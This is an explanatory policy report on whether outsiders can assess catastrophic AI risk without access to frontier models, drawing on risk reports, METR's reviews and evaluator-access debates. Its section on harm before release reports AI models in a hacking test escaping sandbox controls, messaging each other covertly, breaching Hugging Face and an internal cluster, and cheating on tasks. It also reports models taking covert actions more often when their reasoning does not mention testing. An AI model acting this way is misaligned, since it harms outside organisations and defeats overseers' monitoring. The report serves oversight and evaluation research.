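# Does Assessing Catastrophic AI Risk Require Access to Frontier Models?

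## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish estimates of how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe. Governments, researchers and the public must decide how much to trust those estimates. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of very large harm, such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical systems or loss of control over AI. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Some people hold that only the companies that build these models, or the states that host those companies, can judge how dangerous the models are, and that everyone else should therefore take their word for it.

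In this report, an insider is someone who works at a frontier developer and can see its unpublished models, data and methods. Everyone else is an outsider, including foreign governments, academics and the independent evaluators who test models for danger.

### An unreleased model and a government without access

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own systems. Staff heavily used one of these, which the company called Model 2, for coding, data generation and long tasks it carried out by itself. Model 2 existed only inside the company, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" previously.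 It admitted that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went through the company's reasoning claim by claim and found many of the supporting claims "hard to evaluate as an outsider".

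A foreign government that read the report had no way to try Model 2 for itself. It could accept the rating, discount it, or ask for access and wait.

European authorities had faced much the same choice earlier in the year over Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that European authorities could learn almost nothing about the system. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking to join Anthropic's access programme, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson promised that the EU would secure access, if needed, once its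 AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Britain does not host Anthropic either, but its AI Security Institute had access to the model. Tech Policy Press's *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* recounted that the institute published a full set of cyber tests within six days of the announcement, and that the UK government wrote to business leaders about the threat two days later.

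### The argument in four premises

A government that chose to accept the company's rating could defend the choice like this:

1. How large the catastrophic risk from AI is depends on facts about the most capable models.
2. Only people with privileged access and special skill can learn those facts. (Privileged access is any access to a model, its records or its makers that the public does not have.)
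3. Insiders have the access and the skill, and outsiders lack them.
4. When another party has much better evidence and skill on a question, one should defer to that party, which means adopting its judgment in place of one's own.

**Conclusion:** on catastrophic risk, outsiders should defer to frontier developers, or to the states that host them.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and no one seems to defend all of it in print. Its premises appear separately, mostly in work by people who want more scrutiny of AI companies and who draw a different conclusion.

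*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on models that companies keep in-house, comes closest to stating the first three premises together. It says that these models are the first to develop skills useful for cyberattacks or for designing biological weapons, and that their dangers are "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors". It then argues that the US government should require companies to disclose more about their internal systems, and that the government's testing centre should examine models earlier in their development.

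The best support for Premise 2, that the facts are out of reach without access and skill, comes from would-be auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that publishing more information cannot by itself create justified trust, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An advocate of deference could make the same argument, but Brundage and colleagues also held that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and they proposed independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that without deeper access governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. It proposed that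 outside testers get whatever access a company's own testers have, unless the company can show that they do not need it.

The people who know most about what outsiders cannot see accept premise 2 but reject the conclusion. These positions are consistent because premise 3 describes an arrangement that companies and governments can change. Britain's institute, for example, had access even though it was an outsider.

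The strength of premise 2 depends on the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. The company's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the question METR considered most important, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the most sceptical answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate to show it. METR was persuaded largely by its own published test results and by months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field, so an outsider could learn much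 of what mattered without privileged access. Outsiders cannot assess Model 2 in the same way because it has no public users, and premise 2 is most plausible for such models.

The conclusion also names host states, and for them the four premises are not enough. Hosting a developer gives a state power over access to its models, but not necessarily knowledge of them. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored them on July 1, after the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. The US government could therefore cut off everyone's access within days of a release. It is hard to check whether its officials understand the models better than other governments do. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and kept it private,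 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A country that deferred to the United States on these terms would not know what the United States had examined.

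### A weak thesis and a strong one

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running two claims together.

The weak thesis is that someone with privileged access must take part in any sound assessment of catastrophic risk. The strong thesis is that those who own the access should judge the risk, and others should adopt their judgment. An employee, a hired auditor or a foreign institute with the model on its computers could fill the role described in the weak thesis, but only the developer, or a state acting through it, could fill the one in the strong thesis.

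In financial auditing, an accountant cannot certify a company's books without seeing them, but nobody concludes from this that the company should certify its own. Brundage and colleagues cite this precedent and point out that firms also show confidential material to potential buyers, hackers hired to probe their defences, and product-testing laboratories.

The two claims are easier to confuse in AI because the developer is often the only party with access to the model. Any proof that access matters then sounds like a recommendation of the company. If nobody else has access, the company's assessment is also the only informed one available when a government has to make a decision, so a government that accepts only the weak thesis ends up acting on the strong one.

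An experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI is good evidence for the weak thesis but not for the strong one. In the reasoning they write out before answering, models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. The researchers edited that reasoning in OpenAI's model o3 and counted how often the model then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they deleted the statements about testing, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such statements. A tester who could only send questions and read answers could not have made those edits, and might have underestimated how often the model takes covert actions when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. The experiment is no evidence for the strong thesis because Apollo was an outsider whom the developer had let in.

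Outsiders with access also reach judgments of their own. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted text, compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's written policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than METR and concluded that the company had probably passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic itself said it "may imminently meet". This conclusion depended on METR's earlier access, as the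 weak thesis requires, but not on Anthropic's own verdict.

Having access also does not guarantee that a company has looked. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters were off for about 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. They were off when the company prepared its February 2026 risk report. No outsider could have discovered this from public information, which again favours the weak thesis, but insiders did not fix the problem for eleven months.

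A defender of the strong thesis has one good reply, which is that access may not really be transferable. If a visiting expert given every file would still assess the risk much less well than the people who built the model, then needing someone with access means, in practice, needing the owners. Whether this is true depends on exactly what the visitor receives and on what insiders have that no visitor could.

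### Four kinds of access

Evaluators distinguish kinds of access by how far into the system they reach.

| Kind of access | What the assessor gets | What it allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries to the model and its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Trying to draw out a dangerous answer |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Measuring an ability with less random noise |
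| White-box | The whole model: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and the means to train it further | Looking for signs that the model recognises a test and does not mention it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, internal documents and test results, conversations with staff | Checking a company's account of what it did |

The definitions of the first three follow *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which treats information about a model and the time allowed for testing as separate dimensions. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were poorly served on every dimension. Most could only query the model, had limited and often unverifiable information about it, and were given days for testing when they needed weeks.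 Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reading a model's activations can give a very different result from reading its words. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8 percent, while probes of its activations indicated unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, according to figures Apollo Research cites.

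An assessor can have outside-the-box access without any access to the model, so it is a separate kind of access rather than a level above white-box access. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain the figures. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the models. Whether outsiders had access is therefore too coarse a question to be very useful, because an evaluator may hold a model's weights and know nothing about how its owner uses it, or know the owner's records well and never have queried the model.

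### The disclosure test

The argument that insiders are better at assessing catastrophic AI risk rests on four supposed advantages. They can use unreleased models. They have internal data on the capability trend, which is how the abilities of successive models change over time. They have practical knowledge of training large models, some of it tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. They are also skilled at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

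A developer's advantage is secrecy-dependent if it would disappear once the developer shared everything, including its models, records and staff time, with a competent outsider. It is lasting if it would remain after such sharing because it comes from practice, staff or equipment.

Premise 3 supports the argument better if insiders would keep their advantage even after sharing what they know. If the advantage depends on secrecy, insiders know more because they have chosen not to share, sometimes for good reasons, and sharing would address outsiders' ignorance as well as deferring to insiders would. A company cannot easily cite its own refusal to share as a reason for others to trust its judgment. Even if the advantage is lasting, premise 4, the step from better evidence to deference, would still need its own defence.

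A fair reading of "competent" is a person or team with solid training in machine learning and model testing who has never worked on a frontier model as an insider. If the word meant "as skilled as the insiders", the insiders would have no advantage by definition. An outsider given staff time can question the engineers and use their know-how without acquiring it, so an advantage should count as lasting under the test only if the engineers could not convey it by answering questions and showing their work.

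No developer has ever disclosed everything, but some have made partial disclosures to METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning visible, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR went deeper into one company's records, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers go faster. Insiders therefore kept the advantages over the public that depend on secrecy. METR had at least partly overcome that disadvantage, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings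 and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Disclosure left METR and the insiders with much the same doubts about how to interpret the evidence, although METR had needed the insiders to explain the numbers.

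## Models in use inside companies before the public can test them

A frontier developer has a new model for weeks or months before anyone else can try it. This head start is the easiest of insiders' four supposed advantages to measure, because it is a number of days.

### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model, teaching it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. They then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Outsiders see almost none of this and usually do not know the model exists. A company may also have several models in training at once. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

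A model can already act during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that for some tasks the model runs code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the code can reach. The company keeps the logs of these runs.

Testing for dangerous abilities overlaps with training. OpenAI runs its hacking tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models can do. Outside testers may get access at this point if the company invites them. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they have little time, and they often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies grant this access voluntarily, so a tester has to "stay on their good side".

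Meanwhile, staff may have started using the model for their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that disclosed Model 2, describes a review the company carries out before such use begins. Model 2 goes no further than internal use. Outsiders cannot see how many copies are running, which systems they can reach or what they get wrong unless the company reports it.

For other models, the last step is release, usually with a system card, a long document of test results. Outsiders with no special relationship to the company can test the model only after its release. A company can also publish a result long before it lets anyone check it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers noted that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that the public would not have access to it for months.

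### How long outsiders have waited

Four cases give some idea of the delay, though their figures do not all measure the same thing. The figures for the first three come from Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*.

| Model | The clock starts | The clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining ends | Public release | About 7 months |
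| o1 (OpenAI) | First known trace of the work behind it, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use inside Anthropic begins | Anthropic publishes test results | About 1 month |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 15, 2026, the latest date the risk report covers | Anthropic discloses the model, August 14, 2026 | At least 30 days, with no release planned |

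The drop across the first three rows, from most of a year to a month, is weak evidence of a trend towards openness because the three lags are measured between different points. The o1 figure starts from a research project known as Q*, well before there was a finished product to release. The Mythos figure starts late, when staff already had the model, and stops early, on April 7, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out. Outsiders could then read about the model, but most could not use it. The Mythos lag would be longer if it were measured from the end of pretraining to general use, the way the GPT-4 lag is.

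The row for Model 2 gives a minimum, because the model already existed on July 15. The report contains little public information about anything after that date, so even when a company publishes detailed risk reports, its readers are a month behind on the day of publication and several months behind by the time of the next report.

### How far ahead was Model 2?

Anthropic tests its models on CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from its own work. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85 percent. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is a little over a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score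 and 85 percent.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was much smaller on a second measure, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz estimated that this gap equals about a month of progress.

The two measures rank the older models differently. Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the index, by a wider margin than Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, but lower on CoBench. So even people who have all the scores can't give a single answer to how far ahead the hidden model is.

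The range is even wider for people who have only the scores. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's summary that Model 2 was "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz presumed that the model was several releases ahead for internal purposes, and suspected that the index understated it because Anthropic may not have given an in-house tool a full set of general skills. These are very different starting points for estimating risk. A week with the model would probably have narrowed the gap, although an outsider still could not have repeated the CoBench result without Anthropic's test problems.

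### An estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to put one number on the value of everything that insiders learn early. Shlegeris imagines having today all the knowledge that the next n months would bring. The value of inside information is the n at which this would be as useful for making AI go well as a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that comes with it. Shlegeris's median guess is 2.5 months.

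Three kinds of information go into the guess:

- **Safety work and company attitudes.** Employees know much more about how their company trains a model to behave, what goes wrong and how colleagues fix it. They can also see how managers react to bad news. Shlegeris thinks this is the most important part.
- **Model capabilities.** Employees see new models first. Shlegeris ranks this second, because competition now pushes companies to release soon after testing, and because insiders misjudge models too. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised the people who built it.
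- **Algorithms and architecture.** Shlegeris ranks these last, on the view that few secrets about training methods matter for safety.

If this ranking is right, early use of unreleased models accounts for less of insiders' advantage than people who argue for deferring to them assume. An employee's view is also limited, because staff at one company learn about other companies' work when everyone else does, and companies keep some projects secret from their own staff. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is probably closer to the chief executive's than to that of a well-informed outside researcher.

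The 2.5-month estimate is uncertain because it is one person's judgment. The company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median, but nobody has done a proper survey, which Shlegeris says would be welcome. The post gives no separate figure for each kind of information, so readers cannot check how the total was reached. It also leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for one's own research.

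The biggest problem here is that n measures the ignorance of Shlegeris, who talks to people at frontier companies all the time and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks of important secrets. A civil servant in a country with no AI company hears none of this, so their n must be larger, perhaps much larger. This matters because foreign governments are among the main parties that, under this argument, should defer.

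Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow a great deal. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because it had a long lead, and it probably could not do that with a leading model today. But if a company's AI systems speed up its own research, the company may get so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best model to stay in business. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this speedup has begun. AI Frontiers described the same incentive in 2025, asking why a company would give competitors the tools that accelerate its research. Faster research would also mean more progress each month, so a constant delay of 2.5 months would leave outsiders further behind than it does now.

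Model 2 partly fits this prediction, since Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and the company never released it to the public. Anthropic's more ordinary explanation, that Model 2 was one of many experimental versions, may fully account for this.

### From a delay to a gap in capability

A lag in days can be turned into a gap in capability if one knows how fast capability grows. Suppose that capability on some measure doubles every D days, and that outsiders are L days behind. Then the best hidden model is ahead of the best public one by a factor of

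2^(L/D)

METR's time horizon is a suitable measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete on its own about half the time. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported METR's doubling time as roughly seven months, or about 210 days. The table compares this with a doubling time half as long, 105 days. The lags are 30 days for Mythos Preview, 75 days in Shlegeris's estimate and 210 days for GPT-4. The last column assumes that the best public model has a time horizon of eight hours.

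| Lag | Factor if D = 210 | Factor if D = 105 | Task length for the hidden model if D = 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | About 10 hours |
| 75 days | 1.3 | 1.6 | About 13 hours |
| 210 days | 2 | 4 | 32 hours |

A month's delay makes little difference under either assumption. At the faster pace, a seven-month delay would leave outsiders testing a model that can do one day's work while the company used one that can do most of a week's work. The gap depends as much on D as on L, so the same delay puts outsiders further behind when progress is fast.

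The middle row calls for some caution because Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure measures the value of all inside information, most of which is not about capability.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but progress comes in jumps as new models arrive. Anthropic reported a much bigger jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than from Mythos 5 to Model 2. Outsiders who were a month behind during the bigger jump missed far more than a factor of 1.2, but in a month with no new model they may miss nothing.

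L should be the time between the first hidden model at a given capability level and the first public model at that level. This definition gives L an end even if the hidden model is never released, because outsiders catch up when another public model reaches the same level.

Even a correct factor would not measure risk, which often depends on whether a model has crossed a particular capability threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. A delay of a few weeks in which a model crosses such a threshold is worse than a delay of half a year in which none does. The formula also omits how a company trains a model, what it lets the model access and whether anyone is monitoring it, all of which mattered in July 2026.

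### Harm before release

The delay in outside testing is a problem because models can do harm before release, when outsiders can't yet test them.

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems while taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI. No person had told them to do this. The test was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got around the controls, left each other messages in shared infrastructure and searched other organisations' systems for help with their tasks. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

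The models were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident.

The model most responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and never meant to release. An outsider who planned to test it on release would never have had the chance. Its size would not have been a warning either, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which were involved in the incident to a lesser extent. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

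This is the best evidence for the argument that only insiders can judge the risk, because everything that could have revealed the danger as it grew was in OpenAI's logs.

But OpenAI made little use of those logs. A model first sent a message to other models on May 12. In late May a team at the company noticed such messages and saw that models had reached the internet when they should not have. On July 5, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, closed some of the holes and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. By July 8 the models had set up a new one. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that its security had been breached. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked its models to the breach the next day.

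The alarm came 68 days after the first message. The victim, which had no access to the models, publicly disclosed the breach three days before OpenAI noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". If a government had deferred to OpenAI in June, it would have relied on the judgment of people who did not know what some of their colleagues had seen.

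OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One of the models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz noted that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs before Anthropic found out. Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on its monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves badly, and Mowshowitz asked whether the company could be sure it would notice such misbehaviour.

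Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August. Some of the evidence was already in its own records, but it didn't look until another company had trouble.

Outside testing carries this danger too, so outside testers need secure facilities as much as developers do. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that during one of its evaluations, Mythos 5, with its safeguards off and with internet access, had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

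OpenAI responded to the July breach by locking away Internal Model 1, delaying some training and promising stricter isolation and more monitoring. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had again gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

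The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's power than of its judgment. That the company saw a problem and stopped could be a reason to trust insiders, but a model got out two months after the company had learned how badly this could go. Outsiders depend on developers to act, because only a developer can halt its own training run on the same day, but they don't have to adopt a developer's opinion of how large the risk is.

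### If developers shared their unreleased models

This head start depends on secrecy, since most of it would disappear if developers gave competent outsiders the same models and records at the same time as their own staff.

The inquiry into the July breach is a partial test of this. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to form their own view of how the models had behaved. According to their statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Three visitors could therefore investigate an unreleased model's conduct in about a week. But they were invited after the damage had occurred, and they concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the public relies mainly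 on OpenAI's account of the missed signs in May and June.

Outsiders would have had to be present during training to catch the problem earlier. OpenAI found in hindsight that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment and unauthorised messages between models had both become more common during one training run. A tester who received only the finished model would have missed that increase. For this reason, some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training. This would be more intrusive than a week of queries before launch and would give more people access to valuable secrets, but the testers would not need to be employees.

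The experience of hundreds of engineers who work with a model all day is harder to share. They notice habits and failures that no test was designed to find. Much of this is in the logs, though, and the engineers can describe the rest, as Anthropic's researchers did when they explained their figures to METR. The company's remaining advantage is mostly computing power, because an outsider with a copy of the model cannot run it at the company's scale unless the company lends the machines.

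The law so far requires much less than this. Under California's SB 53, as Shlegeris describes it, companies must report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. Officials learn from such a report what the company believes about a model. A report on Internal Model 1 in June 2026 could have included the messages one team had seen in May only if the people writing it had heard about them.

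## Internal data on how fast capabilities are growing

Anyone can plot the test scores of public AI models against their release dates. The slope of that graph, the capability trend, matters for catastrophic risk because it suggests how soon a model might do something dangerous that no current model can. A developer can draw a fuller graph because it also has scores for models it never released and knows the day each model became available to most of its staff. Brinsa counts that date among the most useful facts in METR's study of Anthropic because it puts unreleased and public models on one timeline. A developer also knows how much computation went into each model, how many people it employs and how much of their work they give to AI. These records may help explain changes in the slope.

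Data from unreleased models can change the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) conceded that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise steady. Anthropic's later unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain because they continue the steeper line. The newest internal models changed the interpretation more than the estimate, which rose from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times.

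### One scale for many tests

A single test is a poor ruler for a long trend, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round this. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C and every test a difficulty D on the same scale. Each test also has a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

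score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should get half the answers right, a model at 130 about 12 percent, and a model at 170 about 88 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models and tests connect them, and a new model can be placed with results from only some of the tests. The formula also shows why saturated tests are a problem. A model at 190 should score 98.2 percent on this test and a model at 200 should score 99.3 percent, so a ten-point difference in capability changes only about one answer in a hundred.

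According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the method, and Anthropic adopted its own version when it evaluated Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines public and internal tests and includes the company's unreleased models. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders invented the method, so insiders' only advantage here is the data they can put into it.

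Neither version establishes how much improvement a point represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If a point near 180 stands for a smaller improvement than a point near 140, a company whose models gain points twice as fast may not be improving them twice as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

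Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a study for which METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and went through records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

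Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimates vary a good deal.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
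| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

A rate of 1.9 means that one year now brings roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because it accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lewis's objection therefore matters in practice, because at the bottom of this range there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

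The figure of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speedup. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

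The index alone therefore can't establish that the pace doubled. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can confirm that the published numbers are compatible with a doubling, but they have to trust METR that the redacted evidence favours one.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the METR study's most important result for catastrophic risk, and it is one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

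News reports made the result sound broader. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate was for tasks with clear specifications and gradable results, and it is uncertain how far such gains carry over to open-ended work. For example, a model that solves more graded problems may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run next.

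### What caused the speedup

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, and that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On the simplest arithmetic, if the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But METR called its 80 percent estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and nobody ran an experiment in which part of the company worked without AI.

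Insiders did not agree on the main cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams. Even with much better access than any outsider, they could not tell how much each cause contributed.

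Anthropic's own estimate was similarly uncertain. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. A member of the public could have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as 1.3 or as 1.97, and these suggest quite different amounts of time before AI leads the research. Publishing the estimate would have removed that ambiguity, though not Anthropic's uncertainty about the estimate itself.

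### Why a twelvefold personal speedup is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The people who answered were whoever chose to vote, and they had no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Even an accurate answer would describe individual tasks rather than the company's progress. Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

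1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A twelvefold speedup on 55% of the work (s = 12, p = 0.55) would only about double the overall pace, because engineers still have to wait for training runs and decide what the results mean.

People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time, so the hours saved overstate the value gained. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work.

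Counting lines of code doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done. Every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than twofold, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

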